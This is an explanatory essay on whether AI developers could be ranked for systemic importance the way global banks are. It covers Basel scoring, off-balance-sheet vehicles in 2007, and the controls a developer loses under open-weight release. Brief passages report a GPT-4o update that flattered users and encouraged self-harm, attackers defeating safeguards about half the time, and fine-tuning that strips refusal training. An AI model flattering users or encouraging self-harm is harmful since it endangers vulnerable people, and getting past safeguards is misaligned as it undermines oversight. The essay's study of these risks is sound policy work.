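# Ranking AI developers, models or deployers when risk spreads through open weights

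## How are global banks ranked, and what would the same scheme rank in AI?

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is a bank so large and so connected to other financial firms that its collapse could damage the world economy. Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009, publishes a list of these banks, which must meet extra requirements. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, designed the method for scoring the banks.

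Some writers on AI policy want a similar arrangement for AI developers, the organisations that train AI models, with heavier obligations for more important companies. Unlike a bank, however, a developer can publish a model for anyone to download. Other firms can then change it, sell access to it and build it into their own products, and the developer may never learn who they are. If the harm comes from what those firms do, a list of developers may put the heaviest duties on the wrong organisations.

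### The bank score

The FSB's latest list, released on 25 November 2026, contains the same 29 banks as the 2025 list. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reported only two moves, with BNP Paribas rising to a capital buffer of 2% and the Japanese group MUFG falling to 1%. A capital buffer is shareholders' money, held above the ordinary minimum, that absorbs losses before anyone else has to. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank with a buffer of 2.5%. A further tier at 3.5% is empty, and regulators want to keep it empty as a deterrent to growth, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian news report with the full table. Banks on the list also have to issue debt that authorities can write down in a crisis, keep plans for winding up the whole group, and meet higher supervisory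 expectations for risk management, as the FSB (2025) set out with the previous year's list.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a rulebook chapter whose current version took effect in January 2021, sets out the scoring method. Supervisors collect thirteen figures from each bank in a large sample, mainly the 75 largest banks in the world. The figures fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the score. One category is size. Cross-jurisdictional activity covers claims and liabilities outside the bank's home country, and interconnectedness covers its dealings with other financial firms. Substitutability covers services, such as payments and the safekeeping of securities, that customers would struggle to replace quickly. Complexity represents the time and cost of taking the bank apart.

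Each figure then becomes a share of the sample's total, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent):

$$\text{indicator score} = \frac{\text{the bank's amount}}{\text{total for all banks in the sample}} \times 10{,}000$$

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 for that indicator. Size has only one indicator, so the bank also scores 300 for the category. The final score is the average of the five category scores, which gives size 60 points here. The cut-off for the list is 130, so this bank would fall well short if it had no weight in the other four categories. The tiers, which the Committee calls buckets, are each 100 points wide, and the second begins at 230. A bank with 3% in every category would score 300 and land in the second tier. Supervisors can overrule the scores, but the Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases.

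Each bank's score is its share of the sample total, so the scores would stay the same if every bank doubled its business. The method therefore ranks banks without measuring the total risk in the system. To calculate the shares, regulators need the same figure, defined the same way, from every bank in the sample. They can collect it only because banks keep audited accounts and have to report from them.

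The Committee scores each consolidated group, meaning a parent company and the subsidiaries that count with it. Because it is concerned with the damage that crosses borders when a globally active bank fails, it uses the world economy as its frame of reference and wants data for the entire group, wherever its offices are. The extra capital requirement also applies to the group, though countries that host a subsidiary may impose it there too. Scoring each legal entity separately would reward a bank for splitting itself into national companies. Which subsidiaries count as part of the group is still partly a matter of convention. Some countries include a bank's insurance subsidiaries when they consolidate and others do not, so the Committee had to add insurance explicitly to several indicators to make banks from different countries comparable.

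The score also counts exposures that are not on a bank's balance sheet. Its size indicator is the exposure measure from the Basel leverage ratio, a separate rule that limits how much a bank can borrow against its capital. That measure covers loans, securities, derivatives and off-balance-sheet items such as guarantees and undrawn credit lines. The harder cases are securitisation, in which a bank sells loans to an outside vehicle, and step-in risk, the risk that a bank supports such a vehicle without a contractual obligation to do so.

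The Committee scores the impact a bank's failure would have and deliberately leaves out how likely that failure is. In credit-risk terms, this is loss given default rather than probability of default. A bank fails when it can no longer meet its obligations. Lenders then lose money, customers lose a payment service, and markets lose a dealer. The five categories approximate different parts of that damage. The scheme assumes that all of it starts with one firm's collapse, so a remedy that makes the collapse less likely, such as more capital, addresses the cause.

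### From the developer to the hospital

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. A base model is a general-purpose model from which people make others. Fine-tuning a model means training it further, usually on narrower material, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. A base model's descendants are the models that people make from it by fine-tuning it, merging it with another or compressing it. A base model and all its descendants form a lineage.

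Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and which medicines to continue. A developer trained the base model, and a small software firm fine-tuned it on clinical notes. A host, a service that stores models for download or runs them for customers, runs the fine-tuned version on its own computers. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work. None of the four owns any of the others, so under the bank rules they would be four groups with separate scores.

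The developer's connection to the hospital depends on how it released the model. With access through an application programming interface (API), the developer or another operator keeps the weights, and customers send requests over a network. If the developer runs the service itself, it is also the host, and the software firm fine-tunes the model through the developer's tools. The developer can then log requests, refuse some of them, swap in a corrected model overnight or close an account. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, the software firm downloads it, and the host runs the altered copy, so the hospital's requests never reach the developer's machines. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers who release models this way often cannot feasibly monitor use, and they cannot guarantee other safeguards because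 anyone with the weights can remove them, frequently with little computing power.

The Basel scheme ranks banks by what would follow if they failed. For an AI developer, the answer depends on whether customers use its model through an API or as open weights. If a developer that provides API access goes bankrupt, the service stops and the hospital loses its drafting tool, perhaps on the same day as thousands of other customers. This is close to what happens when a bank that processes payments collapses, and some of the bank categories apply fairly well. A developer is interconnected if many other firms have built products on its service, and hard to substitute if its customers could not quickly move to a rival. Under open weights, the bankruptcy has little effect on the hospital, because the host still has the file and the doctors still get their drafts. They lose only the improvements the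 developer might have published later.

Suppose instead that the developer prospers but its model tends to leave out one of two medicines with similar names. Every hospital that uses the base model may encounter this defect, and so may some that use a descendant, since fine-tuning on clinical notes may not remove it. The developer's solvency doesn't affect this risk. The developer could correct the model for all its API customers at once, but with open weights it could only publish a corrected file, and each holder of the old one would have to notice and choose to switch.

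A bank-style ranking in AI first needs a definition of failure, which could mean losing a service or using a faulty one. Publishing a model's weights makes its developer's collapse less disruptive, because other people's copies go on working, but it also spreads any flaw further and makes a flawed model harder to recall. For flaws, the relevant measure is the model's reach, meaning how much people and organisations use it, whoever runs it. A score based on the developer's consolidated accounts would capture only the use that the developer sells. A developer that published its weights and sold no access could score near zero even if hospitals on several continents used its model.

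### Proposals to treat developers like important banks

Two 2026 papers explicitly borrow the G-SIB idea, but neither gives a formula for scoring companies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that societies have been resilient because many people and institutions made different mistakes at different times. If a few models with similar designs and overlapping training data take over more and more decisions, those mistakes become shared. As evidence that this is happening, the paper cites an estimate that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supplied 88% of the business market for language-model APIs by late 2025. It describes how the G-SIB list works, including the tier that regulators keep empty, and suggests that society might impose "obligations that scale with the systemic importance of any one company", along with measures to help new competitors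 enter the market.

Chin and colleagues make the suggestion in one sentence of a long paper, and they leave open what the obligations would be and how anyone would measure importance. They worry that many decisions will rest on similar models, but the obligations would apply to companies. This difference matters little for models that only their developers operate. It matters more once the weights are public, because a thousand firms that fine-tune one open base model might share its blind spots without buying anything from its developer. The 88% figure is of limited help here because it describes purchases through APIs, so it would not include a hospital that ran a downloaded model on its own computers.

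*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel rules to AI in much more detail. Macroprudential rules target risk that builds up across a whole financial system, rather than the soundness of one bank at a time. Mehta, a researcher at the training programme MATS, thinks AI policy has concentrated on single models and release decisions and has few tools for risk that builds up across companies. He proposes a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions", adapted from the Basel rules. It would cover laboratories whose capabilities, concentration of computing power or integration into other firms' systems would make their failure or compromise a problem for the entire field. Their safety requirements, such as independent audits, limits on how fast they deploy and restrictions on the tools a model may use, would grow with the laboratory's overall footprint, regardless of any single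 model.

Mehta does give a formula, but for models. He calls the quantity Effective Compute-at-Risk:

$$ECAR(m) = C(m) \cdot A(m) \cdot R(m)$$

For a model $m$, $C$ is the effective amount of computation used to train it. $A$ measures how autonomously the model can act, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system seen so far. $R$, also from 0 to 1, is the model's reach, meaning the share of downstream systems and users it could affect if it went wrong, relative to the most widely deployed model. If two models have the same $C$ and $A$ but one has a reach of 0.8 and the other 0.1, the first scores eight times as high. A powerful model used only inside a laboratory would score near zero. Mehta thinks this is too low, so he sets a minimum value of $R$ for any model above a certain capability and has the coordinating agency recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

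Read strictly, $R$ would include the hospital, since its drafting tool is a downstream system that the model can affect. Mehta's proposal counts reach per model but assigns systemic importance per laboratory, and his table of Basel equivalents applies the strictest standards to major providers of computing power as well as to frontier laboratories. He does not say how a released model's descendants would enter the sum, and he does not yet need to, because the scheme covers only the systems that laboratories use internally, for research, testing and their own production work. He leaves external releases to a second phase, on the grounds that internal systems are often the most capable and the least regulated. That is a fair reason to start there, but it means that the most developed version of the bank analogy does not yet cover open weights. Mehta also wants to spare small and open-source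 projects heavy paperwork, which is reasonable for most of them but would need reconsidering if a small project's model had a very large $R$.

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with banks has limits. Capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet, so there are no books to audit, and no market continually reprices a laboratory's risk. Capabilities change in weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years, and no central bank can step in as lender of last resort if a faulty system spreads. He anticipates the objection that his metrics are estimates based on other estimates and could give false assurance. He replies that he is adopting the function of the Basel rules and would test the numbers in pilot exercises. For a ranking, the lack of books is the most serious of these problems. The G-SIB score is a fraction, and regulators needed decades of bank reporting before they could fill in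 the numerator and denominator for something like interconnectedness. A developer can at least count the requests to its own API, but nobody is in a comparable position to count the uses of open weights, which anyone may copy.

### Scorecards and legal thresholds

Existing tables that compare AI developers grade their conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of them from the organisation SaferAI, scores twelve companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues caution that they checked for written commitments, which companies may not keep, and did not judge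 how well the measures would work. They mention two other scorecards, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which cover a wider range of safety practices.

A grade of this kind bears on how likely a company is to let something go wrong. The Basel Committee keeps that likelihood out of the G-SIB score, and it tells supervisors not to consider the quality of a country's safeguards when they adjust a bank's position. A company can therefore rank differently on the two sorts of table without either being wrong. A careful developer whose model half the world's hospitals use would do well on the scorecard and also belong at the top of a list by importance. That list would omit an unimportant developer whose lack of a safety policy earned it a bad grade.

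No regulator or international body appears to have proposed a ranked list of AI developers by systemic importance. Mehta considers the European Union's AI Act the closest precedent. Article 51 of the Act creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The classification applies to the model, but its provider must carry out the resulting duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act does not rank models within the class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that Article 51 should be read to require an actual systemic risk as well as capability, so a model with near-perfect guardrails might not qualify. This argument makes good sense for a model behind an API but is much weaker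 for open weights, because anyone who downloads the file can remove the guardrails.

American state laws start with the company. New York's RAISE Act and California's S.B. 53 place duties only on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. US bills often use training compute, its cost or revenue to decide who is covered. California's earlier S.B. 1047, which never became law, would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering borrowing a different idea from finance. Claims Journal (2026) reported on a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input. The regulator would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that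 supervises its own industry and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan does not involve ranking anyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described it as a replacement for improvised interventions, such as the export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5 for a time.

Developers are an attractive unit to rank because they are few and easy to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argue for regulating firms (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), put the number of American companies that build the most advanced systems at five to ten. Hospitals and software firms that use a published model could number many thousands. But the organisations that are easy to find are not necessarily where the risk is. In the discharge-summary case, the developer may be the only one of the four organisations with no say over what the hospital's software does today.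 Does scoring developers miss where the risk concentrates, and would models, or the firms that host and deploy them, be better units to rank?

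## Does bank risk stay with the bank that created it?

The bank score relies on what each banking group reports about itself, so it works best when the risk from a loan stays with the bank that made it. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks moved more than a trillion dollars of assets into separate vehicles, which let them hold much less capital against those assets. When the vehicles could no longer borrow, the banks still bore most of the losses. A developer that publishes its weights also passes its model on to other firms, so a ranking of developers should take into account how financial regulators dealt with risk that had left the banks they ranked.

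### How a loan leaves the bank

Suppose a bank makes 500 mortgage loans of $200,000 each, totaling $100 million, and its regulator requires $8 of capital (shareholders' money) for every $100 lent. The bank needs $8 million of capital, and it has to fund the loans until the homeowners repay them, which may take decades. If it sells the loans, it gets its money back at once and can lend it again.

The buyer may be a vehicle, a company with no staff or business of its own that the bank sets up to hold the loans. The vehicle has no savings, so it raises the $100 million by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, to large investors. If the paper falls due in two months, the vehicle sells new paper every two months to repay the previous investors, for as long as it holds the loans. Homeowners pay more interest than the investors receive, and the difference covers fees, some of which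 go to the bank.

Investors are willing to lend to a vehicle like this largely because the bank stands behind it. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied conduits, which are vehicles that fund themselves with commercial paper. Commercial banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits and insured them with explicit guarantees. The banks designed the guarantees to carry a lower capital requirement than the loans would have, and banks with less capital did this more. In the example, the bank might need only a small part of the $8 million in capital, but it would still have to find up to $100 million if the investors left.

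Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) worked similarly, usually with weaker promises from the bank. They sold commercial paper and somewhat longer-term notes to buy bank debt and securities backed by pools of mortgages or credit card debt. They kept the difference in interest after paying the bank for advice.

### What happened when the investors left

In August 2007, investors who doubted mortgage-related assets started refusing to buy new commercial paper. A vehicle then had to find cash within weeks, although its assets would take years to pay out. It could sell them quickly at a poor price or turn to the bank. *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2009) reports that the market for commercial paper backed by such assets shrank by $350 billion in the last five months of the year. The version published in 2013 reports that a third of these commercial paper programmes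 suffered a run within weeks. Riskier programmes were more likely to suffer one, so investors distinguished between them to some extent.

Citigroup had sold liquidity puts, which obliged it to fund some of its vehicles if other investors would not. According to the trade publication Asset Securitization Report, in *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008), Citigroup took about $25 billion of assets onto its balance sheet in December 2007 as an alternative to having those puts exercised.

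Citigroup also advised seven SIVs and had said it had no plans to bring them onto its books, according to the Daily Herald's *Citigroup will assume control of 7 structured investment vehicles*. According to a Citigroup fact sheet (2007), the SIVs held $62 billion on 12 December, including $13 billion in cash, and their assets had an average of 3.7 years left to run. They owed $10 billion of commercial paper, due in 2.4 months on average, and $48 billion of notes, due in about ten months. Junior investors, who would bear the first losses, had only $2.5 billion at stake, about 4% of the total.

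Citigroup reported that nearly all the assets had one of the two highest credit ratings and that the vehicles had no direct exposure to American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). If that is right, the vehicles lost their funding without first suffering large defaults. By early December, the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's had indicated that they might downgrade the vehicles' debt. The New York Sun's *Citigroup To Bail Out Its Seven SIVs* reported that Citigroup decided to rescue its vehicles after two other banks, HSBC and WestLB, had done the same for theirs.

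Citigroup rescued the vehicles by promising funding to protect their credit ratings, and accounting rules then required it to put them on its balance sheet. According to its press release, it had already cut their non-cash assets from $87 billion in August to $49 billion, so about $38 billion of assets had matured or gone to other owners. With the $25 billion from the liquidity puts, Citigroup brought roughly $74 billion of non-cash assets onto its books in December.

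Citigroup's case was large but apparently not unusual. In a 2010 draft, Acharya and colleagues found that losses from conduits mostly stayed with banks, and that banks with more exposure to conduits had lower stock returns when the crisis began. They concluded that banks had used conduits to concentrate risk in the banking sector while reducing the capital they had to hold against it. The evidence is strongest for conduits with explicit guarantees, where investors had a contractual claim on the bank.

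The G-SIB list did not exist in 2007, but a score calculated as it is today would probably have counted the liquidity puts as off-balance-sheet commitments. It would have been much less likely to count the $87 billion in the SIVs, beyond any support Citigroup had formally promised. The score could have become accurate only after the rescue, too late to serve as a warning.

### Bringing the vehicles back into view

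Accounting bodies responded to the crisis by widening the test for consolidation. Under American rules since 2010, a company generally has to consolidate a vehicle, even if it owns no shares in it, when it directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or gains from it. The wider test can enlarge the group that the bank score covers, although bank regulators define that group by their own rules, which can differ from the accounting rules.

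Risk retention rules in the United States and the European Union also generally require a firm that turns loans into securities to keep 5% of the credit risk, with exemptions for some kinds of loan. In the example above, the seller would keep $5 million of exposure to the $100 million of mortgages, so it would lose money if it sold loans it knew to be bad. The remaining 95% can go to other investors.

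Neither change deals fully with step-in risk, since a bank may rescue a vehicle simply to protect its reputation. The Basel Committee addressed this risk in its guidelines *Identification and management of step-in risk* (2017), which it expected member countries to implement by 2020. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, describes the procedure in *Step-in risk* (2021).

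A bank first lists the entities outside its regulatory group that it sponsors, invests in or has some other risky connection with. It can leave out any that are too small to matter or that the law forbids it to support. It then assesses whether it might step in to support the rest, using factors such as how much influence it has over them, whether they carry its brand, whether it has helped them before, and whether investors understand the risk they are taking.

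If the bank finds a significant risk, it estimates the effect on its capital and cash and chooses a response. It can treat the entity as part of the group, or count a fraction of the entity's assets as its own. At 20%, an entity with $10 billion in assets would add $2 billion to the bank's exposures. The bank could also limit its exposure to the entity or include a rescue in its stress tests. It reports the results to its supervisor, who can challenge them and ask for more.

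The guidelines impose no automatic capital charge, but a supervisor can penalise a bank with extra capital requirements after it has supported an entity beyond its contractual obligations. The self-assessment is the weak point because a bank has to predict what it would do under pressure. Citigroup changed its position on the SIVs within months, and a form it completed in the summer of 2007 might well have reported little step-in risk. A penalty after a rescue would also come when the bank could least afford it. The guidelines do give supervisors a list of entities to ask about, which a bank's balance sheet alone would not provide.

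### Finance outside the banks

Investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other non-bank financial firms now hold 51% of the world's financial assets, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026). The Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), which covers 29 jurisdictions with over 90% of global economic output, put the sector's size at $256.8 trillion in 2024. The sector grew by 9.4% that year, twice the banking sector's 4.7%, as Knab (2025) reported in *FSB sees strong growth in nonbank finance in 2024*.

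These figures do not measure how much risk has left the banks. A pension fund that buys government bonds adds to the total, even if no bank ever held those bonds. The FSB therefore examines a narrower set of activities that are more likely to create vulnerabilities. It also acknowledges gaps in the data, including poor information on private credit, where funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies.

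Banks remain connected to much of this activity. The FSB describes three main links: non-banks keep deposits at banks, banks lend to non-banks, and funds, insurers and pension funds hold securities issued by banks. A bank might sell a loan to a fund and then lend the fund the money to buy it. The borrower's risk has moved to the fund, but the bank now depends on the fund to repay. The interconnectedness part of the G-SIB score would count the bank's loan to the fund, but the bank's figures would not show what else the fund owned or how much it had borrowed elsewhere.

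### Rules for firms and rules for activities

Regulators can respond with rules for the firms that receive the risk or for the activity that moves it. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, BIS economists Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) offer a test for choosing between the two. They define an activity-based rule as one that constrains a single activity and depends only on features of that activity. A limit on a mortgage's size relative to the house's value can work this way. So can risk retention, if the share a seller must keep depends only on the securities it is selling.

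An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within one firm. A minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it ties how a bank funds itself to the loans it makes. The extra buffer for G-SIBs is also entity-based. The countercyclical capital buffer rises when lending grows too quickly across an economy, but Borio and colleagues still call it entity-based because the amount of capital depends on each bank's overall balance sheet.

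Borio and colleagues favor activity-based rules when an activity can fail even though the firms performing it do not, provided that a regulator can control the activity without considering the rest of each firm's business. They favor entity-based rules when the activity stops because firms fail. They think entity-based rules belong at the core of financial regulation because the main dangers come from combinations of activities. For example, a vehicle that funds long mortgages with short-term paper may run out of cash, even though both are ordinary products. Borio and colleagues also recommend using both types of rule together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the other.

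Borio and colleagues wrote about finance, but their test also distinguishes the two kinds of failure in the discharge-summary example. When a bankrupt developer's API shuts down, the firm's failure has stopped an activity, so entity-based rules for the developer make sense. When the model leaves out medicines, the activity has failed even though all four organisations may still be in business. That is a reason to consider rules for the use of AI in discharge summaries, whoever supplies the model.

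Activity-based rules can still treat firms differently. A regulator could, for instance, set higher operational standards for payment companies that handle a larger share of payments. Borio and colleagues argue that rules aimed at the whole system should be stricter for more important firms, whether the rules apply to entities or to activities. A regulator could therefore rank firms by their share of one activity and ignore their other business. But Borio and colleagues consider this insufficient for large technology companies that offer payments, because the failure of a company with many services could disrupt several activities at once. They suggest that such companies may need to put their financial business in a separate subsidiary, so that entity-based rules can apply only to that subsidiary.

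Rules that cover a type of firm and rules that cover an activity can both miss risk that moves. The International Monetary Fund illustrates this with a grid of three types of firm and four activities. If regulators cover only the second type of firm and one of its activities moves to the first type, they will miss the change, though a rule covering that activity would catch it. But if regulators cover only that activity, firms can escape the rule by switching to another activity with similar economic results.

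Capital requirements applied to banks, so banks moved loans to conduits, separate entities that the requirements barely touched. If a rule instead covered the activity of selling loans, a lender could keep its loans and pay another firm to take the losses, which would transfer much the same risk through a different activity.

### Listing firms that are not banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States tried to extend entity-based rules beyond banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. It can also recommend that other regulators adopt rules for particular activities, but they don't have to.

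The Council designated four companies as systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs): the lender GE Capital and the insurers AIG, MetLife and Prudential. It released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, while MetLife won a court challenge to its designation. The law professors Jeremy Kress, Patricia McCoy and Daniel Schwarcz recount this history in *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In 2017 the Treasury, under Secretary Steven Mnuchin, recommended that the Council put more emphasis on activities than on designating companies.

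A week later, the FSB announced that it would stop updating its list of globally important insurers. In 2018, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors proposed replacing the list with a "holistic framework" that emphasizes activities creating systemic risk across the sector. The FSB has since reaffirmed its decision to use assessments under this framework instead of naming globally important insurers each year. It does publish a list of insurers that must prepare for an orderly closure, but that list serves a narrower purpose.

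Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz want regulators to use both approaches. They argue that regulators cannot detect dangerous interactions within a firm through rules for single activities, and give AIG as an example. AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, and also lent out securities. When the swaps lost value, the firms that had borrowed securities from AIG grew alarmed and ended those deals, which set off a fatal run on the company. A regulator that examined each business separately could have missed the connection. The professors also point out that activity-based rules cover only activities regulators have already identified, whereas a supervisor responsible for a whole firm can notice new ones.

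Designation also gives firms a reason to reduce their risk, because a company that reduces it enough can leave the list. Kress and colleagues contrast this with activity-based rules, which firms can often avoid by changing the activity slightly. The history of conduits weakens that contrast. Capital requirements are entity-based under Borio and colleagues' definition, yet banks avoided them by moving assets to conduits. The AIG example is more persuasive, because separate rules for swaps and securities lending might both have missed what brought the company down.

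The Council's approach has changed with successive administrations. Its 2019 guidance prioritized rules for activities over designating individual firms, and its 2023 guidance removed that priority. In March 2026, the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to the earlier approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal, FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would allow the Council to designate a firm only if rules for activities could not deal with the risk or had not dealt with it adequately.

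Before designating a company, the Council would also have to find that the benefits justified the costs. As part of that analysis, it would estimate how likely the company was to get into serious financial trouble. The G-SIB score doesn't include that likelihood, so a firm whose collapse would be disastrous but seems unlikely could score high and still escape designation under the proposal.

The Council gives two reasons for starting with activities. This approach could address risk across the whole system without putting a few named firms at a disadvantage, and it could leave more of the work to regulators who already know the companies and markets. Under the proposal, the Council could ask an existing regulator to explain in writing how it would deal with a risk. The regulator would have to reply but would not have to act, so this only partly answers the complaint that the Council's recommendations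 have no force.

Treasury staff briefed the Council on the public comments in July 2026, when the Council was still working to finalise the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The Council appears not to have issued a final version by early December. It has not designated any firm for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

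Regulators still rank banks, and they apply rules for activities, such as risk retention and the step-in guidelines, alongside the ranking. One reason the ranking can remain useful when risk moves may be that the bank is often asked for money when a vehicle gets into trouble. When Citigroup took over its SIVs, their assets and debts appeared in its accounts. By contrast, if a hospital's altered copy of an open model harms a patient, the developer cannot take the copy back, and the harm will not appear in the developer's accounts unless someone can make it pay.

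## What does a developer stop controlling when others run its model?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can intervene while people are using it. If another organisation runs the model, that organisation takes over some of the developer's controls. If anyone can download the weights, the developer loses most of its controls and has to rely on decisions it made before release.

### Six controls and four forms of release

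A developer that serves its own model can check who its customers are, monitor requests and ban customers. It can also filter what users send and what the model returns, so some harmful requests fail even if the model would have answered them. It can update the model or withdraw it.

The table below compares these controls across four forms of release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access to AI models, but none covers weights licensed to a cloud provider. The column for licensed weights is therefore inferred from who operates the computers, and actual contracts may differ.

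| Control | Developer's own product | API access for another firm's product | Weights licensed to a cloud provider | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, on every request | Only if the provider runs them | Only if whoever runs the model keeps them |
| Customer checks | Yes | On the firm, rarely on its users | By the provider | No |
| Monitoring | Yes | Of requests, but often not of their purpose | By the provider, which may report back | No |
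| Account bans | Yes | On the firm, which also cuts off its users | By the provider | No |
| Updates | Reach everyone | Reach everyone | Take effect when the provider installs them | Reach only those who install them |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | If the contract allows it and the provider complies | No, existing copies keep working |

If the software firm in the discharge-summary example used an API, the developer would see the firm's requests but might not know that they came from a hospital. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that even API providers have a limited view of how people use their models. The framework is by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Banning the firm would also cut off every hospital it supplied.

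Under a cloud licence, most of the controls still exist, but the provider operates them. The developer knows which company has the weights and can ask it to install a correction or close an account. With open weights, the developer doesn't know whom to ask. It can publish filters with the model, which may prevent some accidents, but anyone running the model can switch them off.

The table records whether a developer can act, but the action may still fail. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune hosted models, which can override the safeguards. An API provider that seldom checks its logs may have little more control in practice than a developer that published its weights.

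### The update OpenAI reversed and the weights it could not recall

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and users did not have to install anything or even know about the problem (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

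Four months later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. If users had found a similar fault in these models, OpenAI could have published corrected files and deleted the old ones from its own pages, but it could not have changed the copies on other people's computers. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger model from one website at more than three million a month.

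Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, and Bengio and colleagues consider such removal a significant barrier to casual misuse. Determined users can still find copies saved or uploaded elsewhere. A developer that is unsure about a model keeps more options by waiting, because it can publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are public.

Central control also lets a developer spread a mistake to all its users at once, as OpenAI did with its faulty GPT-4o update. A hospital with its own copy of an open model could test a new version and keep the old one.

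### Safeguards that come with the weights

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so its effects remain when someone downloads the model, but further training can weaken or remove them.

Users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites research in which well-meaning users did so, and Tse and colleagues report the same effect from common datasets with no harmful content. A software firm that trained a model on clinical notes might therefore unknowingly make it more willing to answer dangerous requests. Its customers would then be using a model whose behavior no longer matched the developer's safety test results.

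### Decisions before release

Before release, a developer still decides what to include in the training data, what to test, whether to release the model in stages, and whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones according to the risk that would remain after release. A developer could publish the weights of a green-zone model, but would restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone one. They argue that the limits should be stricter for open weights than for API access, because a wider range of people can modify the model and nobody can monitor them all. An ability that is acceptable behind an API could therefore rule out publishing the weights.

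The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access through an API, and published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. This is partly the company's account of its own conduct, since Z.AI helped write the framework. Staging a release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them for everyone. Once it publishes the weights, it loses the same controls as a developer that published them on the first day.

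### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If further training can undo safeguards, a developer might do better to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, some on the complete data and others on a filtered version without documents related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

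Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small AI model then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones would be removed. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The researchers then tested the models on facts that relate to biological weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. When the models could not see the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce ability in unrelated subjects.

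The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of the best safeguards the researchers added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added later. The Wikipedia result may matter more to a firm that fine-tunes a model with good intentions.

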